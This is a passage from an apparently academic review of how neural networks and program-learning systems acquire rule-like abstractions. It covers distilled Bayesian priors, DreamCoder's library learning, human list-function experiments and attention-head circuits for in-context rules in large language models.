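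| Language | Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | F-score | Largest $n$ with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A^nB^n$ | 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| | 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| | 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| | 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| | 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |
| $A^nB^nC^n$ | 10 | 8 | 0.83 | 21 |
| | 100 | 11 | 0.71 | 15 |
| | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 38 |
| | 10,000 | 27 | 1 | 66 |
| | 100,000 | 30 | 1 | 82 |

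Well and colleagues consider the last column a failure, since Yang and Piantadosi's program gets every length right. Past its limit, the network ends the string too early, by a margin that grows with $n$. The architecture doesn't explain this error, because an LSTM can count exactly. The first row is still impressive. After seeing ten strings with at most four As, the network got the ending right for 51 As, so it must already have had something that works like an imprecise counter.

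How much the later failures matter depends on the network's purpose. In this language each string has a one-in-three chance of stopping at every step, so strings with more than 25 As occur about once in 25,000, and strings with 39 or more about once in five million. Getting them wrong barely affects a model of typical strings. But a rule that holds up to 38 As and then drifts is not the rule of the language, and the F-score does not measure this difference because it is computed only from the most frequent strings.

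### Less data and less time

McCoy and Griffiths gave each learner between 1 and 10,000 strings from each of the 56 languages. The meta-trained network's average F-scores were close to the Bayesian learner's, while a network of the same design without meta-training needed about ten times as many strings to reach a given score.

The network was also much faster. The Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days to learn one language. The network took at most 2.5 minutes and sometimes 10 milliseconds, not counting the meta-training, which happens only once.

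Ordinary training on the same 25,000 languages, pooled into one large prediction task, gave a much worse starting point than MAML did. Distillation was also less effective with transformers than with LSTMs. McCoy and Griffiths attribute this to LSTMs being better at the counting and copying that these languages require.

### What the prior added in English

The network's speed let McCoy and Griffiths try the same starting weights on a real language, using 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had spoken to their children. This text has 17,096 different words, but the network had been trained only on alphabets of up to ten symbols, so they replaced its first and last layers with randomly initialized ones and kept the rest.

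The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

| Share of the text | Units per layer | Plain network | Meta-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

With all the text, the gain is tiny but consistent over 40 runs. The best earlier model, a transformer, had reached 19.69. The last row shows the largest gain in the study. Distillation never did much harm, but it did little good for large networks with very little text. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs a fair amount of English to adjust weights that suit strings of ten letters.

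The tests of particular constructions are more telling, because two of the constructions correspond to operations in the symbolic model. One of these operations, `Plus`, allows unlimited repetition, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". The researchers checked whether each network gave the ending "is blue" a higher probability after "The book on the chair in the room" than after "The book was on the chair in the room", where it is ungrammatical. The meta-trained network usually did better than the plain one as the number of phrases grew. Without the items on repetition, its advantage disappeared on one set of sentence pairs (73.3% against 73.2%) and was under one percentage point on another.

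Synchrony corresponds to parents often saying the same thing twice. In this text, 2.8% of sentences are identical to the one before. Both networks predicted a sentence better when it directly followed a copy of itself, and the meta-trained network improved more.

These two effects suggest that the network learned specific content from the symbolic model, but they do not show that it learned the model's preference for simple languages. A network distilled from a different prior could settle this, but the English experiments do not include one.

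### Logical concepts

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to categories, where they could compare the network with people item by item. They took the prior from Rational Rules, a Bayesian model (Goodman et al., 2008) that generates logical formulas such as "feature 3 is present and feature 2 is absent", favours short ones, and assumes that some labels are wrong. They sampled 10,000 concepts from this model and used MAML to train a small network without memory on them.

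In one classic experiment, people learned to sort objects with four yes/no features into categories A and B. They saw nine of the sixteen possible objects with labels, then classified all sixteen. No short rule fits all nine, but "A if the first feature is absent" gets seven right, so a learner has to weigh simple rules with exceptions against complicated rules without any. People's uncertainty reflected this tradeoff. They put some of the labelled A objects in A 83% of the time and others only 61%.

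The meta-trained network's probabilities accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers across the sixteen objects ($R^2 = 0.95$), and Rational Rules accounted for 98%. A plain network gave every object the same probability, 0.52, and so accounted for none, but it is a weak baseline because it had evidently learned nothing from the examples. In a well-known set of six concepts, the meta-trained network had difficulty with the same ones as people did. It also matched people in learning one particular category more easily than another, even though a weighted sum of features can separate only the second.

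The network did badly on a concept whose rule is that the last two features have the same value. Under the setting in which wrong labels are very rare, Rational Rules accounted for 95% of the variation in people's final answers, compared with 56% for the network. People put the object with no features in category A, as the rule requires, 66% of the time, while the network gave this a probability of 14%. Marinescu and colleagues attribute this to the rule's long formula, which gave it a low prior probability, so the network was seldom trained on anything like it. The Bayesian model computes its answers as exactly for rare rules as for common ones, whereas the network's learned approximation is worst where the prior supplied the fewest examples.

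### Did the network learn a prior or a counter?

Goodale and Mascarenhas, who criticized Lake and Baroni's network, also doubt that distillation transfers a prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025), they and Lakretz propose that meta-training leaves the network with useful mechanisms, such as a counter, which later training can find quickly. They designed experiments for which the two accounts predict different results.

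If meta-training gives a network a preference for simple languages, then meta-training it mostly on complicated ones should make its generalizations worse. From the strings a, aa and aaa, a learner biased toward short descriptions infers "any number of a's", while one biased toward long descriptions may well infer a list. Goodale and colleagues generated 5,000 languages whose grammars took between 0 and 100 bits to write down, spread evenly across lengths. They meta-trained some networks mostly on the short grammars and others mostly on the long ones. Both groups did far better than networks without meta-training, with no clear difference between them. The researchers concede that their preference for long grammars was actually a preference for medium complexity, because there is no upper limit to how complicated a grammar can be.

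Then they meta-trained each network on a single language, reassigning the letters at random in every episode. A Bayesian learner whose prior contained only that language could learn only the letters, so it should fail on every other language. They tried nine languages from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the memory needed to process them. Regular languages need a fixed amount, context-free languages such as $A^nB^n$ need memory that grows with the string, and context-sensitive languages such as $A^nB^nC^n$ need a more powerful kind of memory.

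Networks trained on one context-free or context-sensitive language learned the other languages at least as well as networks trained on all 5,000. Training on one regular language gave no consistent benefit over no meta-training. This pattern fits the idea that the networks acquire a counter, because a network can process a regular language without one.

As a further check, they replaced the LSTM with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network that cannot maintain a counter of this kind. Meta-training the GRU on the same languages did not help.

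McCoy and Griffiths present distillation as a way to control a network's biases through the choice of Bayesian model. In the experiments by Goodale and colleagues, however, priors with opposite preferences about simplicity produced the same network behaviour, so the choice of prior did not control that bias. The theorem behind the Bayesian reading of MAML does not guarantee such control either. It shows that the starting weights act as some prior over weights, but this prior depends on the architecture and need not resemble the one that generated the tasks.

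Goodale and colleagues inferred the counter from earlier work that had found counters in LSTMs, and did not look for one inside their own networks. Their single-language episodes trained the network on strings of length 1 to 10 and tested it on lengths 11 to 20, so practice at generalizing to longer strings may explain part of the benefit. They also scored their networks differently from McCoy and Griffiths and used nine languages instead of 56. The result from the logical concepts points the other way, since a network that had learned only general mechanisms would be less likely to fail specifically on the kind of rule that was rare in its training. Both accounts could be partly right, with task frequency determining which mechanisms a network practises enough to learn.

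### Training for longer

Well and colleagues raise a different objection, about how the network learns a new language. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout learning. Meta-training only gives the network a favourable starting point, and the loss it then minimises contains no prior, so nothing corrects the network if it begins to memorise.

McCoy and Griffiths had stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the strings, depending on how many there were. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the loss on new strings rose while the loss on the training strings fell. They report this overfitting for all 56 languages, most visibly for those in which new strings rarely repeat old ones. In the language of all strings that start with a and end with b, the ten training strings included only six of the 13,717 different strings in the test set. When the language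 was strings of a's whose length is a power of two, by contrast, almost 96% of the test strings were "a" or "aa", which the network had already seen, so it looked successful there even if it had only memorised them.

One can defend early stopping as an implicit prior, because a few training steps can reach only weights close to the starting point. Well and colleagues answer that the mathematics behind this defence covers linear regression under assumptions that do not hold here, and that meta-training does not determine the right number of training passes. Their objection to the word "prior" is convincing, but their case against the method is weaker, since McCoy and Griffiths optimised the starting weights for short training and used them that way.

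### What the symbolic model still supplies

The symbolic model supplies all the knowledge in the network's starting weights, but the network can run without it once those weights exist. McCoy and Griffiths point out that a single 21-kilobyte program generated all their training languages, whereas the text used to train large language models runs to hundreds of gigabytes. They are contrasting their method with ordinary pre-training, but the comparison also shows how concentrated the designer's contribution is. Repetition and synchrony helped in English because the designer had chosen to include them in the symbolic model.

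If Goodale and colleagues are right, the designer might need only one well-chosen language instead of a full distribution over languages. Choosing that language still requires theory, and they found the Chomsky hierarchy to be a rough guide. Their LSTMs did well on $A^nB^nC^n$ but never fully learned to repeat an arbitrary string, although both languages are at the same level of the hierarchy. They suggest ranking languages by the mechanisms a given architecture can acquire, which would make the choice depend on the network as much as on the grammar.

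Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, cite the distilled network as evidence that networks can have symbolic biases and can handle strings longer than those they were trained on. The figures for $A^nB^n$ support this up to a few dozen letters of each kind. Handling a thousand of each still requires the program, along with a search that may take days and would never finish on English.

The symbolic model serves here both as a learner and as a generator of training tasks, and the same operations are not best for both. Yang and Piantadosi's search performed worse with McCoy and Griffiths's operations than with its original ones, possibly because synchrony makes the space of programs harder to search.

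## Learning abstractions as a library of programs

Yang and Piantadosi chose the operations in their symbolic learner by hand, and McCoy and Griffiths hand-designed their prior over languages. In library learning, a program-learning system instead starts with a few basic operations and adds to them as it solves tasks. Like a meta-trained network, it trains on many related problems and gets better at new ones. But it stores part of what it learned as named functions that people can read and later programs can call, while a network stores everything in its weights.

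The best-known example is DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to extend its own language as it learns. In the hybrid system from *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, by contrast, rules had to fit a fixed format. DreamCoder also supplied the library programs for Kumar, Correa and colleagues' tile game.

### Search, compression and dreams

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the training tasks. A neural network estimates from a task's examples which functions a solution is likely to use, and the search tries the most probable programs first.

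In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for fragments that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions. It measures usefulness by description length, the number of bits it takes to write down the library $L$ and the solutions $\rho_x$ to all the tasks $x$:

$$-\log_2 P(L) \;-\; \sum_x \log_2 P(\rho_x \mid L)$$

Adding a function makes the library larger, so it helps only if it shortens the solutions by more than that. DreamCoder stops adding functions when no addition reduces the combined size of the library and the solutions.

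The dreaming phase trains the network. DreamCoder usually has only 100 to 200 training tasks, too few for a large network, so it makes up more. It assembles random programs from the library and runs them on inputs from the real tasks to create new tasks. The network then learns to predict the solutions. Half of its training data comes from these "dreams" and half from tasks solved while awake. The dreams are much like meta-learning episodes, except that DreamCoder's task distribution changes as its library grows.

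The library and the network reduce the amount of search in different ways. Ellis and colleagues describe this amount as roughly the number of likely options at each step, raised to the power of the program's length. Library functions make programs shorter but add options, and the network reduces the number of likely options. If it cuts them from 30 to 10, for example, the search for a program with five calls becomes $3^5 = 243$ times smaller.

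### Naming a shared fragment

Ellis and colleagues illustrate the abstraction phase with two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In simplified notation, the first solutions look like this:

```
double(xs)   = if empty(xs) then [] else cons(head(xs) + head(xs), double(tail(xs)))
minusone(xs) = if empty(xs) then [] else cons(head(xs) - 1, minusone(tail(xs)))
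```

Here `head` is the first element of a list, `tail` is the rest, and `cons` puts an element at the front. Both programs walk through the list in the same way, but the part that differs sits in the middle of the shared part. DreamCoder therefore has to rewrite the programs before it can pull the common part out. The result is a function that programmers know as `map`:

```
map(f, xs)   = if empty(xs) then [] else cons(f(head(xs)), map(f, tail(xs)))
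double(xs)   = map(x -> x + x, xs)
minusone(xs) = map(x -> x - 1, xs)
```

A rough measure of description length is the number of symbols to the right of the equals signs, counting "if … then … else" as one. The original programs have 13 and 12 symbols. `map` has 12, and each of the new programs has 6. A similar program that adds three to every number would need 12 symbols without `map` and 6 with it.

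| Programs | Symbols without `map` | Symbols with `map`, including its definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (`double`) | 13 | 18 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 |
| 3 | 37 | 30 |
| 10 | 121 | 72 |

Defining `map` barely reduces the total length of the code when two programs use it, but reduces it by 40% when ten do. The actual calculation is in bits and includes a further small penalty, because each new function adds an option at every later step of the search.

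Rewriting the programs takes the most computation. Even with a limit on how much a rewritten program can differ from the original, Ellis and colleagues count about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings in this example. They store these rewritings in a data structure that shares their common parts. Building it takes minutes, while listing every rewriting would take centuries.

Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, proved that finding the single best new function to add to a library is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof covers even the simplified case where each program is a flat row of symbols. The problem is hard because a longer fragment saves more each time it occurs but fits fewer programs.

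### What the library was worth

DreamCoder's list-processing domain had 218 problems, split evenly between training and testing. DreamCoder built about 20 library functions, many of them from earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, used that to find the $n$th largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. In the starting language the same program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

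On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after, with ten minutes per problem. With the competition's larger time allowance, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, after inventing operations such as the inner product of two vectors.

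Ellis and colleagues tested the system without its library and without its network, and the full system always solved the most new tasks. It solved nearly all the drawing and tower-building tasks, while no reduced version or rival system solved more than 60%. It also beat versions that stored whole solutions instead of shared fragments, which suggests that both the compression and the extra memory matter.

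### People and programs on a hundred list functions

Unlike DreamCoder's tests, which did not include people, *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) compared people and machines on 100 hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule repeats every element, so [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly all participants worked it out within three examples. About half never worked out a rule that outputs the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.

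The analysis covers 389 people recruited online. For each rule they had eleven trials, in which they saw an input, typed the output they expected and then saw the right answer. They averaged 52.1% correct, and averages for individual rules ranged from 4.2% to 86.8%. Programming experience made little difference, with averages of 49% for people with none and 53% for people with a lot.

Rule and colleagues counted a person as having learned a rule at the first trial after which they made no more mistakes. Half of the rules had been learned by at least one person after one trial, three quarters after two, and 99 of the 100 within eight. For 54 rules, at least half of the participants had learned the rule within eight trials.

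The researchers' own system, MPL (MetaProgram Learner), searches over instructions for revising programs as well as over programs. For the repetition rule, one instruction stores the examples as they are:

$$F[1,3,9,7] = [1,1,3,3,9,9,7,7]$$

A second splits each example into a first step and a remainder, which gives a series of smaller facts:

$$F[1 \mid 3,9,7] = [1,1 \mid F[3,9,7]], \qquad F[3 \mid 9,7] = [3,3 \mid F[9,7]]$$

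A third instruction lines these facts up and replaces the parts that differ with variables, which gives $F[x \mid y] = [x,x \mid F\,y]$. The three instructions are easier to find than the finished program because they build much of it from the data. In 82.8% of cases, the instructions were at least as simple as the program they produced.

The table compares MPL with its rivals when each had a large budget. All except Codex used nearly the same basic operations.

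| System | Method | Budget per trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPL | random changes to revision instructions | 500,000 steps | matches people |
| Fleet | random changes to programs | 500,000 steps | matches people |
| Codex | early OpenAI language model, writes Python | one answer | near the bottom quarter of people |
| RobustFill | small network that writes programs | 10 minutes | at or below the bottom quarter |
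| Enumerate | DreamCoder's search, with no library or training | 10 minutes | at or below the bottom quarter |
| Metagol | builds logical proofs | 10 minutes | at or below the bottom quarter |

The difference between MPL and Fleet appears with smaller budgets. At 5,000 steps per trial, MPL learned at least 84% as many rules as it did with the larger budget, while Fleet's results fell sharply. Performance on a small budget matters for a model of people, whose median answer took 14.7 seconds. Rule and colleagues estimate that even at a few milliseconds per idea, a slow responder could consider only 3,000 to 6,000 ideas.

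Rule and colleagues make clear that the benchmark favours MPL, since they picked problems that suit the kinds of revision it can make. MPL found a non-recursive solution for 97.0% of the non-recursive problems but a recursive one for only 34.4% of the recursive problems. It never made a correct prediction on several rules that most people handled well, such as adding up a list or reversing it. The comparison with Codex also favours MPL, since Codex had one attempt and no way to check it.

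### What stored programs give and cost

A learned program, like one written by hand, is exact for inputs of any length, and people can read it. A handful of examples is often enough to find it.

But somebody has to choose the starting language. To test how little DreamCoder could start with, Ellis and colleagues gave it only recursion and a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It rediscovered `map` and other standard functions while solving all 20 of its introductory programming tasks, but this took about a year of computer time, spread over 64 processors. They concluded that it is better to build in generally useful operations and let the system learn the specialised ones.

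DreamCoder's other weakness is messy data. When a task consists of input–output pairs, DreamCoder gives a program a likelihood of either one or zero, so a single wrong example rules out the correct program. It can handle some irregularity by learning programs that make random choices, as it did for text patterns with exceptions, but Ellis and colleagues still regard pervasive noise as a main challenge for the approach.

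### Language models propose the programs

Language models have eased these limits because they can write plausible programs in Python without a special-purpose language. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on Rule and colleagues' 100 functions. The model wrote 64 guesses in English, condensed them to eight, turned each into several programs, and revised the programs that failed on the examples. Its mean accuracy was 48.7%, close to the human 52.1%. When GPT-4o wrote a program directly, its accuracy was 35.9%.

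The procedure needs up to 257 model calls per trial, and a good score doesn't mean it found the right rule. Each trial had only one test item, and a language model judged that 45.4% of the programs that passed it did not match the true rule. The correct rule was among the 64 guesses in only 46.4% of trials.

The system in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small set of hypotheses, each with an English description and a Python program. After every new example, a language model proposes revisions, and Bayesian updating favours hypotheses that fit the examples and have short descriptions. With only five proposals per example, the system was better than Rule and colleagues' system, which used 500,000 search steps, at predicting which of 250 list functions people find hard.

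The same system reproduced two patterns in how people handle an example that doesn't fit a rule. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the category is "numbers around 30", and stick to it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes late in the sequence, they settle on multiples of three and ignore 31.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that language models alone did not solve the list problems or match people. But they deliberately avoided models trained to reason step by step, so this is little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. It is better evidence that, in a search, a network that makes good guesses can replace hundreds of thousands of blind ones, while explicit programs still do the checking.

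### Libraries that go unused

A language model that can write programs should also be able to build a library of them. *VeriBase* (2026), which builds libraries of theorems for checking software, describes several successors to DreamCoder. Stitch finds fragments shared across programs more efficiently than DreamCoder, and LILO combines Stitch with a language model that writes programs and documentation. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver collect lemmas, which are small proved results that later proofs can use.

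Retests of two such systems found little benefit. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) reported that LEGO-Prover and TroVE, which collects Python functions for mathematics problems, hardly ever reused what they had stored. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), by the same researchers, examined 189 proofs that LEGO-Prover had completed with GPT-4o mini. No stored lemma appeared word for word in more than one of them.

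With GPT-4o and equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method without a library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation, and with equal computation its score fell to 23.8%. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that TroVE's advantage over plain sampling also nearly disappeared when both used the same number of samples. TroVE's developers had reported 20% against 12% for plain sampling. In the re-evaluation, plain sampling reached 24%, and TroVE reached 25% after the researchers fixed an error in its code.

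These results are consistent with DreamCoder's. DreamCoder has to assemble every program from small parts, so naming a common combination greatly shortens its search. A language model has already learned `map` and thousands of other functions, so storing them again helps little. *ToolLibGen* (2025) reports that tools help a model only when they contain useful knowledge, and that gains are much harder to get on unfamiliar problems. The retests used models from early 2025 or before, but stronger models have learned more functions, so a library of general-purpose functions would, if anything, help them less.

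People reuse what they store. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple shapes, and let them save any intermediate shape as a "helper". Almost everyone saved some. In one version, hidden shapes recurred in groups of four patterns, but no pattern was a short step from another. In that version, the helpers people saved most often shortened the construction of the whole series, including later patterns, more than those chosen by DreamCoder-style compression or by GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting. Search without a library reached its computing limit by the ninth pattern.

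Hernandez Cano and colleagues infer that people choose helpers for the tasks they expect, while DreamCoder compresses only the tasks it has already seen. The researchers did not build a system that predicts future tasks, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The human result also pools the choices of 30 people, so it may look better than any one person's library would.

### When a learned solver beats the model that wrote it

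A language model can also store a whole method of search instead of individual functions. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chains of text replacements. The solver sees words before and after the changes and must find the replacements and their order. The order matters because replacing a with b and then b with c turns the word "a" into "c", while the opposite order turns it into "b". Linguists describe historical sound changes in a similar way.

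Naik and colleagues collected about 100 successful and unsuccessful examples of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, reasoning about such problems. They gave these to coding agents, which wrote ordinary programs that search for the replacements. The finished programs make no model calls. The costs below include writing them.

| Method | Chains of 2–5 steps, % solved | Chains of 2–20 steps, % solved | Cost on the longer set |
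|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, best of 32 attempts | 93.8 | 68.4 | $57.83 |
| Qwen3.6 agent, solving each problem itself | 87.2 | 24.9 | about $224 |
| One solver written by the Qwen3.6 agent | 65.7 | 74.7 | $0.85 |
| Seven solvers together | 91.3 | 84.7 | $7.11 |
| Seven solvers, then gpt-oss-120b on the failures | 93.9 | 85.8 | $19.89 |

The most informative comparison is between the two Qwen rows. On the longer set, the agent solved a quarter of the problems by working on them one at a time, while a program written by the same model solved three quarters for less than a hundredth of the cost. On short chains, the agent did better than the program because there was less to search.

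Naik and colleagues found a similar division in a test of logical rules. One solver solved 46.8% of the hardest problems, about the same as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but across all levels it was well behind gpt-oss-120b with repeated feedback. The comparisons do not include the frontier models of late 2026, which may have narrowed the gap in accuracy. A solver that needs no model calls would still be far cheaper to run.

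People again chose the language, which contains only short replacements. The benchmark also accepts any program that reproduces the examples, so an accepted program may not be the rule that produced them. On the longer chains, the solvers' accepted programs were on average more complicated than the originals.

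## Rule-like circuits inside language models

In every experiment described so far, researchers chose the learning problems, whether through a meta-grammar, a prior over languages or a list of programming tasks. Nobody designed the task distribution for large language models. They train on documents that people wrote for other purposes, yet they learn in context. Researchers have asked what in the data produces this ability, and have examined the internals of several models to see whether any part works like a rule.

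### Why predicting text rewards using the context

Suppose an article introduces a newly discovered beetle with an invented name and then uses the name twenty times. The network's weights contain nothing useful about the name, but a network that uses the first paragraph will predict the later sentences better than one that ignores it, so training favours networks that use it. The article is much like a meta-learning episode, with its opening as the support set and the rest as queries.

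Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, argued that text lies between ordinary training data and meta-learning episodes. Common words recur constantly with fairly stable meanings, which rewards memorising them. Rare words tend to come in bursts, and many words change meaning with context, both of which reward learning from context.

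To find out which properties matter, they trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the network had to predict. Every character kept its label throughout training, so the network could always answer by memorising the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label from the context instead.

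One test used two characters absent from training, with four labelled drawings of each, so networks had to learn the labels from the context. Another used familiar characters whose labels did not appear in the context, so networks had to recall them from training. Networks learned more from context when more of their training sequences were bursty, when there were more characters, when a character could have several labels, and when drawings of the same character varied more. In most of these experiments, the networks that learned more from context also memorised less.

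Language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues reproduced this by making some characters much more common than others. They gave the character of rank $x$ a probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and 12,800 characters (including rotated and flipped copies), the ten most common make up about 29% of the data. The network memorised those ten and still learned new characters from context. With larger values of $\alpha$, it lost this ability. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same formula with $\alpha = 1$.

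The architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks of matching size never did better than chance on the new characters. In-context learning could also fade with longer training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced this fading in a two-layer transformer. The network first copied the label that stood beside the matching drawing. Later it used the label it had memorized for the character and only checked that this label was somewhere in the context. In-context learning persisted when the final drawing was identical to one in the context, rather than another drawing of the same character.

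### Three kinds of attention head

These experiments show when a network learns from context but not how it does so. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism in 13 open models. Their main task used two rules, ABA and ABB, with random word fragments, as in this prompt:

```
iac   ilege  iac
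ptest yi     ptest
ks    ixe    ?
```

The answer is "ks". Only the pattern of repetition matters, so prior knowledge of these fragments doesn't help. Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

A transformer processes text in layers, each containing many attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives weight to certain earlier positions and copies information from them. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that together solve the task.

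| Kind of head | Layers | Where it acts | What it attends to | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | third item of each solved line | the matching item earlier in the line | "iac" and "ptest" have the role A |
| Symbolic induction | middle | end of the prompt | third items of the solved lines | the next item has the role A |
| Retrieval | late | end of the prompt | first item of the unfinished line | "ks" |

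The first step removes the particular words. A symbol abstraction head uses the words to find the match but copies mainly the match's position in the line, so its output is nearly the same for "iac" and "ptest". The retrieval heads turn a role back into a word.

### Moving a rule from one prompt to another

Attention patterns alone do not prove that these heads cause the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore copied a head's output from one prompt into another, a technique called activation patching. The second prompt in this case was "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks". It follows the ABB rule, but its solved lines end in the same words as before and its answer is also "ks". A head that carries only words should have the same output in both prompts, and patching it should change nothing. If a head carries the role, patching should make the model answer "ixe" to the first prompt. The researchers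 scored the effect as

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

where $c$ is the original prompt and $c^*$ the patched one, $y$ is the original answer ("ks") and $y^*$ the expected new one ("ixe"). The function $f$ gives the model's score for an answer on a logarithmic scale, so $s = 1$ means that patching multiplied the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 2.7.

Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, and even the strongest had modest effects individually, scoring about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. But when the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only once almost all the heads were disabled.

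Nine of the 13 models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, were nearly perfect when given ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The other four, all versions of the older and smaller GPT-2, did badly and had no reliable symbol abstraction heads.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, measured the heads' combined effect in Gemma 2-2B, which has 208 heads. She recorded the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads on prompts with ten examples, then patched them into prompts that contained only the unfinished line. Answers that followed ABA rose from 1% to 56%, and answers that followed ABB rose from 8% to 73%. The model completed the same line with the line's first or second word, depending on which rule the ten examples had followed. Patching randomly chosen heads left the ABA figure below 1%.

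Wessel concludes that the circuit is already in the weights and that the examples only strengthen the signal passing through it. One would expect this if ordinary training on text had worked as meta-learning.

### How varied the training data must be

Researchers cannot rerun the training of a large language model with different text to see when such heads appear, so Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB prompts with one solved example each. They used the difference between the network's average internal states for the two rules to replace one rule with the other inside the network. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts in which the answer then changed to that of the opposite rule. A high rate means the network represents the rule separately from the words.

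| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 50 words, two rules | 0% |
| 100 words, two rules | 5% |
| 100 words, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 words or more, two rules | close to 100% |

The case with 100 words and two rules is the most revealing because the network answered new prompts correctly even though its flip rate was only 5%. It had found a solution based on word statistics. Much longer training eventually raised the flip rate sharply, the reverse of the fading that Singh and colleagues saw.

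Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each word always had the same role, A or B. The networks reached near-maximum accuracy on such prompts, but the flip rate was close to zero. When the researchers reversed the roles at test time, the networks trained on 100 words failed, while those trained on larger vocabularies still did well.

Transformers without some of their characteristic features also had high flip rates, as did plain networks without attention. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity matters and architecture does not. Chan and colleagues' failure with recurrent networks seems to contradict this, but the tasks are very different, since Li and Webb's prompts contain five words, while Chan and colleagues' networks had to match new drawings across a sequence of 17 items. Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only the first part of the circuit in the large models. In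 place of symbolic induction and retrieval heads, they used a single rule-dependent transformation of the internal state.

### Letters in an unfamiliar order

Letter-string analogies are harder than ABA because the rule involves more than repetition. If "i j k" becomes "i j l", then "w x y" should become "w x z". Llama-3.1 70B solved 99.2% of these problems when the rule moved the last letter forward, and 82.0% when it moved the first letter back. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages here, plus another step. The retrieval heads seem to fetch "y", and later layers turn it into "z". The model's knowledge of which letter comes next is therefore not part of the circuit that handles roles.

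This may explain a weakness that critics had already found. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) recount the dispute in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then repeated the test with altered alphabets, such as one ordered m, q, a, t, z, where the successor rule turns "m q a" into "m q t". GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate, while people did about as well as before. One of the models' errors, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), was to replace the last letter with a fixed letter instead of applying the rule.

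Webb and co-workers replied in 2025 that models did better on altered alphabets when they could run code for tasks such as counting. They took this as evidence that the models' grasp of analogy extends beyond familiar material. The extra step in Llama fits their view, since a model could assign the roles correctly and still look up the next letter in the wrong alphabet. But a person who knows what "next" means can apply it to any printed list without writing a program, so the models' need for code supports part of the criticism.

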